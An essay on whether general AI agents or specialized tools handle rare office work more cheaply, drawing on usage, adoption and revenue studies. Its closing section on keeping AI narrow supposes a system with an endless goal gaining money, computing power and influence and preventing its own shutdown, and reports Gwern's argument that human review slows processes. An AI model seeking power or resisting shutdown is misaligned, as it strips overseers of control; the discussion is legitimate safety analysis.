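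The agents never saw the tests, so an office that gives its agent good tests might do better. This again favors frequent tasks, because they provide more past cases to test against. *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* (2026) also found that building on agent code lowered later success more often than building on human code. The clearest sign of trouble in the code was small, unintended changes in the software's behavior.

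People still did most of the upkeep on agent-written code in 2025. In *To What Extent Does Agent-generated Code Require Maintenance?*, Sawada, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) followed 508 agent-written files and as many human-written ones in 100 popular projects. The agent-written files changed about half as often in their first month, but people made 83 percent of all later changes to them. The lower rate of change could mean the code was good, developers avoided it because they found it hard to understand, or nobody was using it. Newer agents may do more of the upkeep, but if a person has to do it, M stays close to its old level.

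### Giving the agent written procedures

An office can also keep using the agent and store what the agent needs to know about a job. Anthropic's Agent Skills are a common format for this. A Skill is a folder with a file of written instructions and, optionally, scripts, templates and reference documents. The agent first sees only each Skill's name and a short description. If a Skill seems relevant, the agent opens the full instructions, then reads the other files or runs the scripts as needed. Connected tools work similarly. A developer describes a database or program in a standard form that agents can use to call it.

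Loading the instructions only when they are needed keeps costs low. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the median instruction file is about 1,200 tokens long, so reading it once costs about a cent at Claude Fable 5.2's prices. By contrast, when García-Carrasco and colleagues gave a model all the recorded runs of a request every time, each task cost three times as much as with the ordinary agent.

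Li and colleagues tested how much Skills help on 87 tasks, using 18 combinations of a model and the software that runs it as an agent. Experts wrote the Skills for general classes of problems, without including the answers to the test tasks. On average, Skills raised the pass rate from 33.9 to 50.5 percent. For office work, it rose from 40.5 to 53 percent. The largest gain was in natural science, at nearly 29 points, and the smallest was in mathematics, at about 10.

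These averages probably overstate the benefit on ordinary work, because the researchers rejected proposed tasks on which Skills made no measurable difference. Even among the 87 tasks they kept, agents did worse with Skills on 13. Some Skills prescribed an unnecessarily heavy procedure or replaced a better approach the agent would have used on its own. Shorter Skills helped more, with gains of about 20 points on tasks with compact or standard-length Skills and less than one point on tasks with comprehensive documentation.

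Agents were poor at writing their own Skills. In three of the combinations, agents that wrote instructions before each task and then worked from them had pass rates 8 to 12 points lower than with no Skills. The agents that wrote García-Carrasco's programs did much better, perhaps because they had records of successful runs and could test what they wrote. An office would therefore do better to have the agent write its instructions after a job has gone well, and to have someone check them.

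With a large library, the agent also has to choose the right Skill. Li and colleagues found that choosing was usually not the main problem when each task came with its own small set of Skills. *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (2026) found smaller gains when agents had to search a large collection. Claude Opus 4.6 still improved from 57.7 to 65.5 percent on a general test of agents when it searched for Skills and did some rewriting of those it found. *Skill-Use* (2026) scored agents on whether they opened the right Skill, followed its procedure and avoided forbidden actions, and the best setup scored only 0.613.

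The main attraction of Skills for rare work is that offices can share them. If one university publishes instructions for merging pension rights from three countries, another might need only an hour to adapt them. That would cut the agent's set-up cost for the job from $200 to $30, and the agent would become cheaper than a person at two cases a year instead of about 12. Universities couldn't share everything, because each has its own patent agreements and finance system.

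Shared Skills and $3,000 tools would together shift the agent's range from about 11–5,400 instances a year to about 2–270. Programs written by agents would take over the more frequent tasks, and the agent would take over rarer tasks from people.

### Using smaller models for frequent work

For frequent work that still needs a model, a firm may be able to use a smaller one. It could fine-tune an existing small model, which means training it further on examples of one kind of work, or use distillation, which means training a small model to reproduce a large model's answers. Both bring back a fixed cost for each task type, because the firm has to collect examples, train the model and test it. A router, which sends easy requests to a cheap model and difficult ones to an expensive one, needs no new model for the task.

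The savings are limited if people still check the results. In the running example, each use of the agent costs $12, and only $2.50 of that is computing. Suppose a small model costs $10,000 a year to train and test, and almost nothing to run. It would need 4,000 instances a year to pay for itself. If someone could write down the steps, a $3,000 program would be cheaper long before that. Training a small model therefore makes most sense for frequent steps that a program can't handle, such as reading messy invoices.

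Large price differences, like the one between DeepSeek V4 Pro and Claude Fable 5, make routing more attractive. If a firm tried DeepSeek's model first and used Fable for the 20 percent of results that weren't good enough, the average cost per task would be $0.03 + 0.2 × $3.48, or about 73 cents. But the firm has to recognize the bad results, and that is hardest for rare jobs.

A cheaper model with good instructions can also match a more expensive one without them. In the tests by Li and colleagues, DeepSeek V4 Flash passed 44.7 percent of tasks with Skills, while Claude Opus 4.7 passed 42.1 percent without them in the same software. Opus 4.7 still did better when both models had Skills, passing 53.1 percent.

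The choice of model matters much less once a program handles most of a task. When García-Carrasco and colleagues replaced the small decision model in their programs with a larger general one, the programs solved just as many tasks. Each run cost seven times as much at October 2026 prices, but the difference would be only about $113 over a million runs.

Many firms that could use cheaper models don't. OpenRouter is a service that makes it easy to switch between models. MIT Sloan reports that from May to September 2025, closed models, which only their developers can modify freely, had close to 80 percent of the usage on OpenRouter and nearly 96 percent of the revenue. Customers therefore paid about six times as much per token for closed models as for open ones, which anyone can download and adapt. Some customers presumably needed the better quality, and open models have improved since then.

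Open models provide the best evidence of how people use specialized variants. Kaye, Smith and Thompson studied the 108,074 most downloaded models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them. These account for 99.5 percent of the site's more than 53 billion downloads. Developers made many of them by fine-tuning, compressing, merging or adapting other models. Demand is very uneven. At release, a model in the top percentile has about 600 times as many downloads as the median model, and after six months about 900 times as many. The median model's weekly downloads fall by about 68 percent within ten weeks of release.

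When another developer's variant of a model first became popular, weekly downloads of the original rose by 76 to 99 percent. This suggests that general models and their variants often make each other more popular, although a model that is already becoming popular may also attract more people to adapt it. Many of the variants are not specialized for particular tasks. A compressed model, for example, may do all the original's tasks on a cheaper computer.

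Model variants are evidently easy to make. Hugging Face (2026) counts more than 2 million public models, about half of which have fewer than 200 downloads. The 200 most popular account for 49.6 percent of downloads. A model with few downloads can still be useful, for example to a company that trained it to process its own invoices. Companies have little reason to publish such models, so the download figures probably miss much of this specialized use.

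### Whether people will build the tools

In *AI, tools and transformation*, the technology analyst Benedict Evans (2026) doubts that cheap code will lead office workers to make their own software. He argues that most people are not tool-builders. A good divorce lawyer thinks about clients and cases all day, not about what better legal software would do. Even someone who looks for things to automate may not see the problem, or may solve the wrong one, and cheaper programming doesn't help with any of this.

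Changing how a company works is also slow. A new way of paying suppliers might affect 500 people in five departments, and the person who thought of it can't make the others adopt it. Evans expects work to move gradually from improvised methods, such as spreadsheets and email, to official software once many people do it often and mistakes become costly. An accounting firm that hires thousands of graduates a year uses dedicated software to manage them, while a small firm that hires five uses a shared folder. Work sometimes moves back to spreadsheets when the software is too rigid.

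In the cost formula, Evans's objection concerns a part of F that coding agents don't reduce. The objection is weaker when a clerk asks an agent to handle a patent estate, since nobody has to design a tool or persuade another department to use it. Microsoft's system also avoids part of the problem by finding recurring work automatically. But Microsoft, unlike most university personnel offices, employs many engineers who can build such a system.

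Data on software developers show a similar gap between writing code and delivering something people use. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub. They matched each developer who adopted an AI coding tool with a similarly active one from a year earlier. With all three generations of tools, from code completion to agents that work alone, developers recorded 180 percent more code changes and worked on 50 percent more projects, but published only 30 percent more releases.

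The researchers attribute this to steps that still depend on people, such as reviewing changes and launching products. They also found that the number of new apps rose in three of the four marketplaces they examined, but total use of new apps didn't rise in any of them. So even tool-builders turned only part of the extra code into finished software.

The study leaves out software that companies write for their own use. A clerk's script for salary changes doesn't need a public release or an app store audience, so it could avoid some of these delays, though somebody still has to review it and decide to trust it. The figures are therefore better evidence about vendors' products than about small office tools.

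### Choosing an arrangement

The choice depends on whether someone can write down the steps and how often the job will recur before those steps change. The volumes below come from the running example, with a tool that costs $3,000 a year.

| The work | Arrangement | Instances a year |
|---|---|---|
| The steps vary, or the job is rare | The agent does it, using stored instructions if the job is likely to recur | Any number if the steps vary, otherwise up to about 255 |
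| The steps are fixed and past cases are available as tests | The agent writes a program and helps to repair it | More than about 255 |
| The steps are fixed, but one needs reading or judgment | A program runs the job and calls a model for that step | Depends on how much checking the program saves |
| That step is very frequent, and a small model passes the same tests as a large one | The firm trains a small model for that step | More than about 4,000 |

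A job can contain several kinds of work. Welty (2026), in *Bring-your-own-agent breaks the app*, gives the example of following hundreds of news feeds. Ordinary software should fetch the items and remove duplicates, while an agent judges which ones matter. Looking after a house, by contrast, involves few records, and each repair is a separate problem, so an agent with access to the documents may need no special software.

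An office often can't predict how many times a job will recur. In that case, it can start with the agent, keep records of the successful runs, and order a program once the agent's extra cost has added up to the program's price. For a $7,500 program that saves $11 per use, that happens after about 680 uses. Ignoring upkeep, an office that follows this rule spends at most twice what it would have spent if it had known the number of uses from the start.

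## Reading the evidence of what firms buy and use

Firms soon learn what an agent or a tool really costs once they adopt it, so we can check the estimates so far against what firms buy and use. The long-tail argument leads to several predictions about these choices. If the opposing view is right, specialized products will do most of the work, either because most valuable work is frequent or because vendors can pool demand for the rest.

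| What to look at | The long-tail argument predicts | The opposing view predicts |
|---|---|---|
| What people use general AI for | A great many task types, with no small group dominating | Mostly a few frequent tasks |
| Competition between products | General products take business from specialized ones | Specialized products hold their ground or gain |
| Small firms | Many use AI on work that could never pay for its own tool | Few use AI, except in products from specialist vendors |
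| Frequent work | Specialized products survive | Specialized products survive |

Both sides expect specialized products to survive where volume is high, so finding them there doesn't support either side.

### How concentrated use is

The largest recent study of AI use at work, *How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues, August 2026), covers ChatGPT Enterprise, the version of ChatGPT that OpenAI sells to organizations. It draws on 8.7 million messages from 973 organizations, each observed six months after it signed up. An automated system sorted the messages into 60 kinds of task. In a given week, more than half of active users used ChatGPT for documentation or technical writing, and nearly half used it for technical digital work. Large shares also used it for research, planning, legal work, data analysis or taxes.

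Messages were concentrated in fewer kinds of tasks than users were. Much of the volume came from writing documentation, doing technical work and drafting messages, while many people used the product for legal and financial tasks, each of which took relatively few messages. This roughly matches the long-tail argument's prediction, since workers are using one product for several unrelated kinds of work, some of them only occasionally.

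Chatterji and colleagues also interpret the many messages outside the main categories as a long tail. But those messages are spread across the 48 categories below the top twelve, and with only 60 categories in all, even one with few messages covers a broad field. "Legal and regulatory work", for example, would include both a standard supplier contract and a dead professor's patents.

Anthropic sorts conversations with its Claude models into the much finer list of O*NET tasks. It reports separately on Claude.ai, where people type their requests, and on its programming interface (API), which developers use to build Claude into their own software. The table combines figures from Anthropic (2026), a March report on one week in February, with figures from Anthropic's previous report.

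| Share of use held by the ten most common tasks | August 2025 | November 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude.ai | 23% | 24% | 19% |
| API | 28% | 32% | 33% |

For comparison, if use were spread over all 18,838 O*NET tasks according to Zipf's formula with an exponent of 1, the top ten would hold 28 percent. Use of Claude.ai is less concentrated than that, and use of the API is more concentrated. The difference makes economic sense, because connecting Claude to a company's own software is a fixed cost, so companies do it for jobs that recur, such as answering billing questions. Sales outreach and financial market monitoring each at least doubled their share of API use in the three months to February. Someone typing into a chat window has no such cost to recover and can use it for any one-off task.

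However, the drop from 24 to 19 percent on Claude.ai is weak evidence that firms are using AI for rarer work. Personal use rose from 35 to 42 percent of conversations over the same period, as new users asked about sports results and home maintenance. Coursework fell from 19 to 12 percent, partly because students in some countries were on vacation. Coding was also moving from Claude.ai to the API.

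A more recent report, Anthropic (2026), published in June, gives no figure for the top ten tasks but includes an example of a rare task. Most people file a tax return once a year, and on April 14, the day before the US filing deadline, conversations about taxes were eight times as common as on an average day in May. People evidently bring tax questions to a general model even though specialized tax software is available, but they may still use that software to file.

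### Why the labels matter

Estimates of concentration depend heavily on how researchers label the work. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, compared chat records with a national survey that asked workers which of their tasks they used AI for. The ten most common tasks made up 46 to 61 percent of use in the chat records from Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft, but only 22 percent in the survey. (Their task categories differ from those in Anthropic's reports, so these figures are not comparable with the 19 percent above.)

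Their explanation is that software labeling a chat usually has no information about the user's job. More than 15 percent of ChatGPT conversations get the label "Edit written materials or documents", although only 2.4 percent of workers have jobs for which O*NET lists that task. For most people, editing is part of a larger task, such as preparing a report or a legal document. A clerk's request for help with a letter to a dead professor's heirs would probably get the same label as a novelist's request for editing.

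Chat records therefore exaggerate how concentrated use is. The survey, in turn, probably misses most rare tasks, because it covers only the ten most important tasks in each worker's occupation. Bick and colleagues also describe adoption as widespread but shallow. Workers use AI for many tasks, but for most of these, fewer than half of the workers who do the task use AI for it.

Another way to look for rare work is to measure how often people use AI for tasks outside their own job. Chin and Richmond (2026), in *Work at the Frontier*, found that 16.8 percent of work-related ChatGPT messages concerned tasks associated with another occupation. Among messages associated with a particular occupation, the share was 43.5 percent. OpenAI's *How AI is expanding what people do at work* (2026) describes the sample as more than 800,000 messages from US users and gives the example of a salesperson exploring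 customer data that might once have gone to an analyst.

Such a task is common for analysts but probably rare for this salesperson, who wouldn't buy an analyst's software for it. This is the best evidence so far that people use one general product for various tasks they seldom do. However, the messages show only that people sought help, not whether the results were good enough to use.

So the first prediction holds for breadth. People use general AI for many kinds of work, and more widely than chat records suggest. The data don't yet show how much of that work is rare.

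### How coding distorts the totals

In June 2026, *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues) examined the use of Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, which can also draft documents and analyze data. Among users with organizational accounts, only 17.3 percent had used Codex in the previous four weeks, but it produced 63.3 percent of the text, measured in tokens, that the whole group received from OpenAI's products.

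The gap is wide even within one profession. Codex produced 26.8 percent of the text for the average engineer but 88.3 percent for all engineers together, because a minority used it very heavily. Among legal staff, the figures were 1.9 and 17.6 percent.

Measured by volume, AI use is therefore mostly software work done by agents, even though most users have a chat assistant that they use for many purposes. Revenue probably tracks volume more closely than the number of users, since heavy users tend to pay more. A general-model company could thus earn most of its money from one very frequent kind of work, and its growth would then be weak evidence about rare and varied tasks.

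Coding can also make AI use look more varied than it is. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, breaks each job into many small calls to the model, and Anthropic's system labels those calls as separate tasks, which spreads one common activity over many categories. Anthropic says this is why the concentration of tasks in its API traffic barely changed while coding's share of that traffic grew.

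Programming is also unusually well suited to AI because developers can test code quickly. More code doesn't necessarily mean more finished work, as the small rise in software releases on GitHub showed.

There are signs that Codex, which was designed for coding, is becoming a more general tool. The number of users who aren't developers is growing faster than the number who are. Within OpenAI, legal and recruiting staff hardly used Codex in January 2026, but it produced about 20 percent of their AI text by early April and about 75 percent within another month.

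But OpenAI is a very favorable setting for adoption. Its staff can use the product without limits, get training, and work next to the people who build it. A university personnel office has none of these advantages. Johnston and colleagues themselves treat the company as an example of what may happen when adoption is easy, rather than as a typical employer.

### Adoption by small firms

Small firms are an important test because they can least afford a specialized tool. The Census Bureau asks a national sample of US businesses every two weeks whether they use AI in any business function. In results up to August 9, 2026, which Poleg charts in *AI adoption by firm size*, about a fifth of the smallest employers and more than a third of the largest said yes.

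From December 2025 to early May 2026, 17 to 20 percent of all firms used AI, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). The rate was 37 percent for firms with at least 250 employees, 32 percent for those with 100 to 249, and just under 20 percent for those with four or fewer.

A fifth of the smallest firms is a large share compared with earlier automation. In the calculations on computer vision, more than 99.99 percent of firms were too small to automate anything with a tool of their own. The share of firms using AI of any kind is already close to the 23 percent that Lashkari and colleagues expect computer vision to reach by 2035. The third prediction partly holds, because millions of small businesses use a technology that few of them could have paid to develop.

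The trend fits it less well. Among firms with fewer than 20 employees, the rate hardly moved between December and May, although AI models improved a great deal. If only the cost of building tools had held small firms back, and general products had removed that cost, the gap with large firms should be closing. Something else must be stopping them, perhaps the time needed to set up an agent and learn to use it. They may also have little work for it, as a roofing company has less paperwork than a bank.

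Very different firms would also give the same answer to the survey question. A florist who once asked ChatGPT to write an advertisement would answer yes, and so would an insurer that uses AI in every department. The question doesn't distinguish general AI products from specialized ones, so a dentist whose X-ray software includes an image classifier could also answer yes.

Until November 2025, the Bureau asked about AI used "in producing goods or services", a narrower question than the one behind these figures (Federal Reserve, 2026). Part of the apparent jump in adoption around that date comes from the new wording.

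*The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), which uses a supplement to the survey, reports that 18 percent of firms used AI between November 2025 and January 2026, and that these firms accounted for 32 percent of employment. Of these firms, 57 percent used AI in three or fewer business functions. TechInformed, in an article comparing the Census and OpenAI studies, lists the most common functions as sales and marketing (52 percent), strategy and business development (45 percent) and IT (41 percent). Among firms whose workers used generative AI, nearly 65 percent reported using it for only one to three types of task.

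This looks very different from the breadth that OpenAI found, partly because the OpenAI study covers unusual firms. Among US public companies, the median adopter of ChatGPT Enterprise had 2,934 employees in 2024, compared with 424 for the median company without it. Adopters had also spent more on research and on building up their organizations. A large company is more likely to find a use for AI in legal work because it has a legal department.

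The Census survey may also miss rare uses because one person answers for the whole firm and may not know, for example, that a clerk used AI once for an unusual pension case. Even so, the survey is evidence against the first prediction for typical firms, most of which seem to use AI for a few recurring purposes.

Larger companies were more likely to buy ChatGPT Enterprise, but among companies that had it, the larger ones used it less per employee. This is a hint in the other direction, since people in smaller companies may each handle more kinds of work. But it could also be that large companies gave access to only some departments at first.

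### How firms build their agents

Anthropic interviewed people at 58 companies for *Working with AI* (November 2026), which is unrelated to the 2025 study of occupations with the same title. In the interviewees' experience, AI often paid off most where a firm had redesigned jobs and workplaces to suit it. Each firm has to do that work itself, and sharing a foundation model with other firms doesn't reduce it. All 58 companies use Claude, so the interviews can't show why other firms chose a specialized product instead.

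The most detailed technical evidence is a year older and comes from *Measuring Agents in Production*. Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 teams that had deployed agents and surveyed developers of 86 such systems between April and November 2025.

| Design choice | How common it was |
|---|---|
| A closed model from a leading AI company | 17 of 20 teams |
| A model with no further training by the firm | 14 of 20 teams |
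| A workflow whose steps the developers fixed in advance | 16 of 20 teams |
| At most ten steps before a person steps in | 68% of surveyed systems |
| People check whether the results are correct | 74% of surveyed systems |

One team's agent helped doctors get insurance approval for treatments. It always looked up the patient's coverage, then reviewed whether the treatment was medically necessary, then identified risks. The model could decide how to do each step but not which steps to do.

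Such an agent is evidence for both sides. Its model is general, so the hospital shares the cost of training it with the model's other users. The product built on the model is specialized, and someone had to design the steps, connect the records and test the results for this job alone. Teams in regulated fields spent months collecting and labeling test cases. Most teams also wrote their own software to run the agent, partly because ready-made frameworks didn't fit their systems.

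These systems fall between the general agent and the specialized tool in the earlier cost comparison, because months of engineers' time cost far more than the $200 assumed for setting up an agent on a new task. Firms could afford this because the jobs were frequent. About a quarter of the surveyed systems had at least tens of thousands of daily users. The third premise therefore holds for the model but largely fails for the last-mile customization, at least in the systems firms were building in 2025.

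Several teams said they did not train their own models because a trained model has to be retrained whenever a better base model comes out. Using instructions instead mostly avoids this recurring cost, although instructions can break too, and some teams kept old models running because a new one disrupted their agent. The teams also considered the price of a leading model negligible compared with the pay of the doctors and senior engineers whose time it saved. The exceptions fit the cost model well. For example, one team trained an open model for maintaining computer infrastructure because the volume of work made a leading model too expensive.

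This doesn't mean that firms rarely give agents open-ended work. Pan and colleagues looked for systems that a development team had built and deployed. If a clerk asks an agent to sort out a patent estate, no team has built a system for the task, so it would fall outside the study. Pan and colleagues also drew their participants largely from their own professional networks, and they warn against treating the percentages as estimates for all firms.

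Limits on autonomy have probably also loosened. The teams were using models such as Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3. Johnston and colleagues estimate that the share of individual Codex users who made at least one request that would take an experienced person eight hours rose from 2.1 percent in December 2025 to 25.6 percent in May 2026. People who hand over a full day's work are unlikely to intervene after every ten steps.

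### Comparing revenue

If general products are taking business from specialized ones, it should eventually show up in sales. But sales are hard to compare because companies count revenue differently. In September 2026, news reports put OpenAI's annualized revenue at about $70 billion, and a correction in October lowered that by $20 billion. The higher number counted sales through partners in full, as Anthropic does, according to Axios's *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (2026). AI companies' shares fell on the news (Wheatley, 2026, *AI stocks crumble on report that OpenAI's annualized revenue is much lower*). The $20 billion accounting difference was many times the revenue of most specialized AI firms.

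Older figures give a rough comparison of revenue. In November 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, expected the company's annualized revenue to pass $20 billion by the end of the year. That month Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, announced that its annualized revenue had passed $1 billion. Harvey, which makes AI software for lawyers, had passed $100 million that August. Coding and law both employ many well-paid people who do similar things every day, so both sides predict that specialized products will succeed there.

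Some of this money is counted twice. Suppose a law firm pays $100 for a specialized product and its maker pays $40 of that to a general-model company. The maker reports $100 in revenue and the general-model company reports $40, though the law firm spent only $100. If the maker switches to a cheaper model and pays $10, total general-model revenue drops by $30, even though the lawyers still use the same product.

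OpenAI's revenue also includes millions of personal subscriptions, which have no counterpart among legal or medical products. A useful comparison would track what the same firms spend over time on general products, specialized AI products and ordinary software for the same work. Without such data, we can't tell from total revenue whether general products are displacing specialized ones, so the second prediction is still untested.

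### What share prices record

Investors have acted as if the second prediction were true. In early February 2026, shares in software and data companies fell sharply after Anthropic released add-ons that let its Cowork agent do legal and other office work. Thomson Reuters, which sells legal research, lost more than a tenth of its market value in a day.

General-model companies have since gone further into business software. In July, OpenAI launched Presence, which 第一财经's *AI进化速递丨OpenAI推出OpenAI Presence* (2026) described as a move into that market. Presence is meant to automate parts of customer support, sales and other business work, according to 东方财富网's *报道：OpenAI即将推出一款名为OpenAI Presence的新企业软件* (2026).

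A share price reflects what investors expect a company to earn for many years, so it can fall a long way before the company loses a single customer. In a standard formula, the price is

P = D / (r − g),

where D is next year's payment to shareholders, r the return that investors demand and g the yearly growth they expect. With a return of 10 percent and growth of 6 percent, a share is worth 25 times next year's payment. If investors lower their growth forecast to 4 percent, it is worth 16.7 times the payment. The price has dropped by a third, and the company's current sales are the same as before.

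A fall in an established software company's share price also doesn't show what investors are afraid of. They might expect general agents to do the work directly, or they might expect coding agents to make software so cheap to write that customers build their own tools or new rivals appear. Either fear would lower the share price, but the second outcome would increase the number of specialized tools.

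Customer support and sales are also among the most frequent kinds of office work, so firms already have enough of it to justify paying for specialized tools. If OpenAI wins customers there, that would show that general-model companies are strong competitors, but not that rare tasks gave them their advantage. A product aimed at one business function is also partly specialized.

Share prices reflect expectations, which can change quickly in either direction. Neither February's fall in software shares nor October's fall in AI shares changed what a personnel office could do more cheaply with an agent. If the first fall counts as evidence for general AI, the second should count as evidence against it.

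### Chinese models that firms can adapt

Some American companies are building on open models from Chinese developers. In a November 2026 report, the Republican chairs of two House committees name Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of Cursor as examples, and say companies choose these models because they cost little, perform well and are easy to customize (The Record, *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*, 2026).

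Only the last of these reasons concerns specialization. A company that downloads a Chinese model and uses it unchanged has chosen a cheaper general model. If it then trains the model further on its own customer messages, it has made a specialized one, though it still shares the original developer's costs with everyone else who downloads the original.

The named companies are at least the kind that should benefit from specialization. Airbnb and DoorDash handle very large numbers of bookings and deliveries, and a coding tool may call a model many times for each user. In the earlier example, training a small model made sense above about 4,000 instances a year, and firms of this size would exceed that for many routine tasks. Of the 20 teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed in 2025, three used open models, either because their volume made closed ones too expensive or because regulations prevented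 them from sharing data.

The fourth prediction therefore holds, as both sides expected. Open models may also help specialized products compete more generally, because a vendor that can run its own model doesn't have to buy from a company that might launch a rival product. The House chairs see a security risk in this dependence on China and want to keep the models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. If firms had to stop using them, specialized products would probably become more expensive to run, which would favor the large American suppliers of general models.

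### The rarest tasks don't show up

For three reasons, none of these sources can directly test whether general agents do the rare work that nobody would build a tool for.

AI companies protect their users' privacy by publishing only totals for groups of conversations. In its June report, Anthropic merges occupations with few survey respondents into similar ones. The rarer a job is, the more likely it is to be hidden in a larger group, because describing a single unusual pension case might identify the person it concerns.

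Samples are also too small to catch the rarest work. A job that accounts for one conversation in ten million will usually be missing from a sample of a million, the size Anthropic used in February. Ten thousand such jobs would together make up 0.1 percent of use, and ten million would make up all of it. In either case, hardly any single job would appear in the sample more than once.

Finally, a fixed list of tasks can't show jobs that aren't on it. Anthropic found that almost all of the tasks in its February data had appeared in earlier samples. People might have stopped finding new uses for Claude, but new uses could also have gone unnoticed, because the labeling system would file an unlisted job, such as the dead professor's royalties, under a familiar task, such as calculating payments.

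An AI company could avoid these problems without revealing what anyone asked. For each work conversation, its software could count how many others in the past year dealt with essentially the same job, and the company could publish only how many conversations fell in each range of counts. If a tenth of the conversations concerned jobs that came up fewer than 100 times worldwide, no specialist vendor could expect to serve that work. The company would also need to ask a sample of those users whether the result was good enough to use, because otherwise a clerk who tried the agent once and then did the job by hand would count as a success.

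## Judging whether AI can be kept narrow at an acceptable cost

How much work only a general agent can do profitably matters for safety as well as business, because some plans for safe AI avoid building such agents. These plans are motivated by a worry about goals with no natural end. A system whose job is to maximize a company's value forever could pursue that goal by gaining money, computing power and influence, and by preventing anyone from switching it off. None of this would help a translation program do its job, however capable it became, because the job ends once the sentence is translated. If AI stays a collection of bounded tools, people still make the decisions that connect the tools' work.

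A plan to keep AI narrow can be technically sound and still fail commercially. If general agents do the same work for much less money, firms that follow the plan will pay more than firms that ignore it.

### Drexler's many services

Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) gives the fullest account of how AI could become able to do anything without becoming one all-purpose agent. Its basic unit is the service. In a 2019 summary of the report with the same title, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah defines a service as a system that delivers bounded results for some task, using bounded resources in bounded time.

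Developing a new service is itself a service, so the collection can grow to cover any task. If a clerk asked for help with a dead professor's royalties and no service covered it, the process would go roughly like this:

1. One service interprets the request and asks the clerk about anything unclear.
2. Another suggests an implementation, perhaps by combining services that already exist.
3. Other services build the new one and test it.
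4. Once it is in use, a monitoring service watches its results, and developers upgrade it.

Drexler sees several safety advantages in this separation. The finished product doesn't contain the machinery for developing AI, so developers can test it before release and expect it to stay the same. They can also limit what information each part receives and have independent systems look for faults in each other's proposals. Drexler doesn't consider the arrangement safe by default, because the same services could help someone build a dangerous agent. He also sees no clear boundary between such services and dangerous agents.

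Drexler also pictures all possible tasks as a space, with each service as a tile that covers a region of similar tasks. If no existing service covers a task, a service that develops other services has to create one. Drexler notes that this takes longer to start and requires a fuller description of the task. This extra work is a fixed cost for each new type of task, and it can't be spread over repeated uses if the task comes up only once. Agents that write programs have since made part of this work cheap, but not checking and maintaining the new service.

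Drexler's own point about sharing costs has the same limit. If N copies of a system pool their experience, the training cost per copy and the time needed to gain a given amount of experience both fall in proportion to 1/N. This greatly helps a fleet of self-driving cars but hardly helps with patent estates.

Drexler's better answer for rare tasks is that something rare in one setting may be common in another. Children seldom chase balls onto roads, but they often chase them on playgrounds. A component that has learned how people behave in many settings would handle a child running onto the road better than a system trained only on driving. The royalties task might likewise consist of familiar steps, such as reading a contract and calculating shares. But something still has to join those steps, and Drexler's critics focus on that problem.

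### Why the services might merge

Shah's main objection is that end-to-end systems tend to outperform structured systems, which are built from separately designed parts. In end-to-end training, developers train one network on a whole job, from raw input to final result. By 2019 this had beaten structured approaches in computer vision and language processing, and the same seemed to be happening in robotics. Shah expected services to arrive first because structured systems need less computing, but he thought a single general system would do better at most tasks once someone could build it.

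Ngo (2019), in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, argues that AI services might not stay separate because many complex tasks don't divide cleanly. To write his critique, he had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind, revise it as he went and draw on wide background knowledge. He couldn't see how one service would understand the ideas while another wrote the critique. Developers could insist that people be able to understand each part and its connections, but he expected such systems to lose to ones that learn their own internal structure.

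Ngo also observes that people use much the same mental abilities for most of what they do. If many services need similar abilities, building them once is more efficient, preferably in a system that picks up new tasks quickly without retraining. This is close to the third premise of the long-tail argument. A system that could combine services for any new task would also need a broad understanding of the world and might have to carry out long-term plans, so it would be much like the agent the proposal was meant to avoid.

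In response to the end-to-end argument, Drexler said that end-to-end training works well within one task, but that general ability involves many tasks with different goals. He found it implausible that training a single system would be the best way to get both witty conversation and skillful driving.

Foundation models have since shown that the critics were partly right. A single model can now converse, translate and write code, which is why Barnett thought Drexler's picture needed revising. But most of the teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed in 2025 had fixed their agents' steps in advance. The merging that Shah and Ngo predicted has gone much further in the models than in the products that firms build on them. In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, a recent restatement of his view, Drexler emphasizes the products, writing that systems with many components have become dominant and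 that "agentic" workflows organize behavior around particular tasks.

### What the economics of firms suggests

In *How Lumpy AI Services?*, the economist Robin Hanson (2019) compares the argument to an old one about capitalism. Marx and Engels expected every industry to end up under one monopolist, but most scholars now think that even unregulated firms would not grow that large. It usually makes sense for a firm to do work itself only if the work needs close coordination with the firm's central decisions, or if a useful contract with an outsider is hard to write. Otherwise, smaller units tend to be more efficient.

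Hanson calls a service that covers many tasks a "lump" and expects large lumps only where similar reasons apply. He thinks Drexler's critics, like earlier critics of capitalism, exaggerate how easily big unified things form. Even the best machine-learning systems of 2019 had a lot of internal structure, and he expected systems of much larger scope to need more.

However, rare work often meets Hanson's conditions for lumping tasks together. Agreeing on a contract for one patent estate may take as long as agreeing on one for a thousand, and nobody can specify the later steps until the earlier ones are done. By his reasoning, an office would hire outside specialists for payroll and a versatile clerk for odd jobs, as many already do. A general agent would compete for the clerk's role. The saving from training one model for many tasks is another reason for large lumps, but Hanson's essay gives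 no estimate of its size.

### The advantage of acting without a person

The writer Gwern makes a different argument, about autonomy, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. Gwern calls an AI a "tool" if it only provides information, as Google Maps does when it suggests a route, and an "agent" if it acts. By this definition, a chat assistant that can discuss any subject is a tool, even though it is not specialized.

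Gwern argues on economic grounds that people slow a process down. If they account for a share h of the time it takes, speeding up everything else can make it at most 1/h times as fast. For example, a trading program that spends half its time waiting for a person can at most double its speed. In Lijo's figures for professional tasks, expert review limited GPT-5's speedup to a factor of 3.6, when the limit would otherwise be about 90.

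People can also make the results worse. In "advanced chess", where a person and a computer play as a team, grandmasters at first chose most moves and used the computer to catch blunders. By around 2007, teams were increasingly losing because of the human partner's mistakes, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square.

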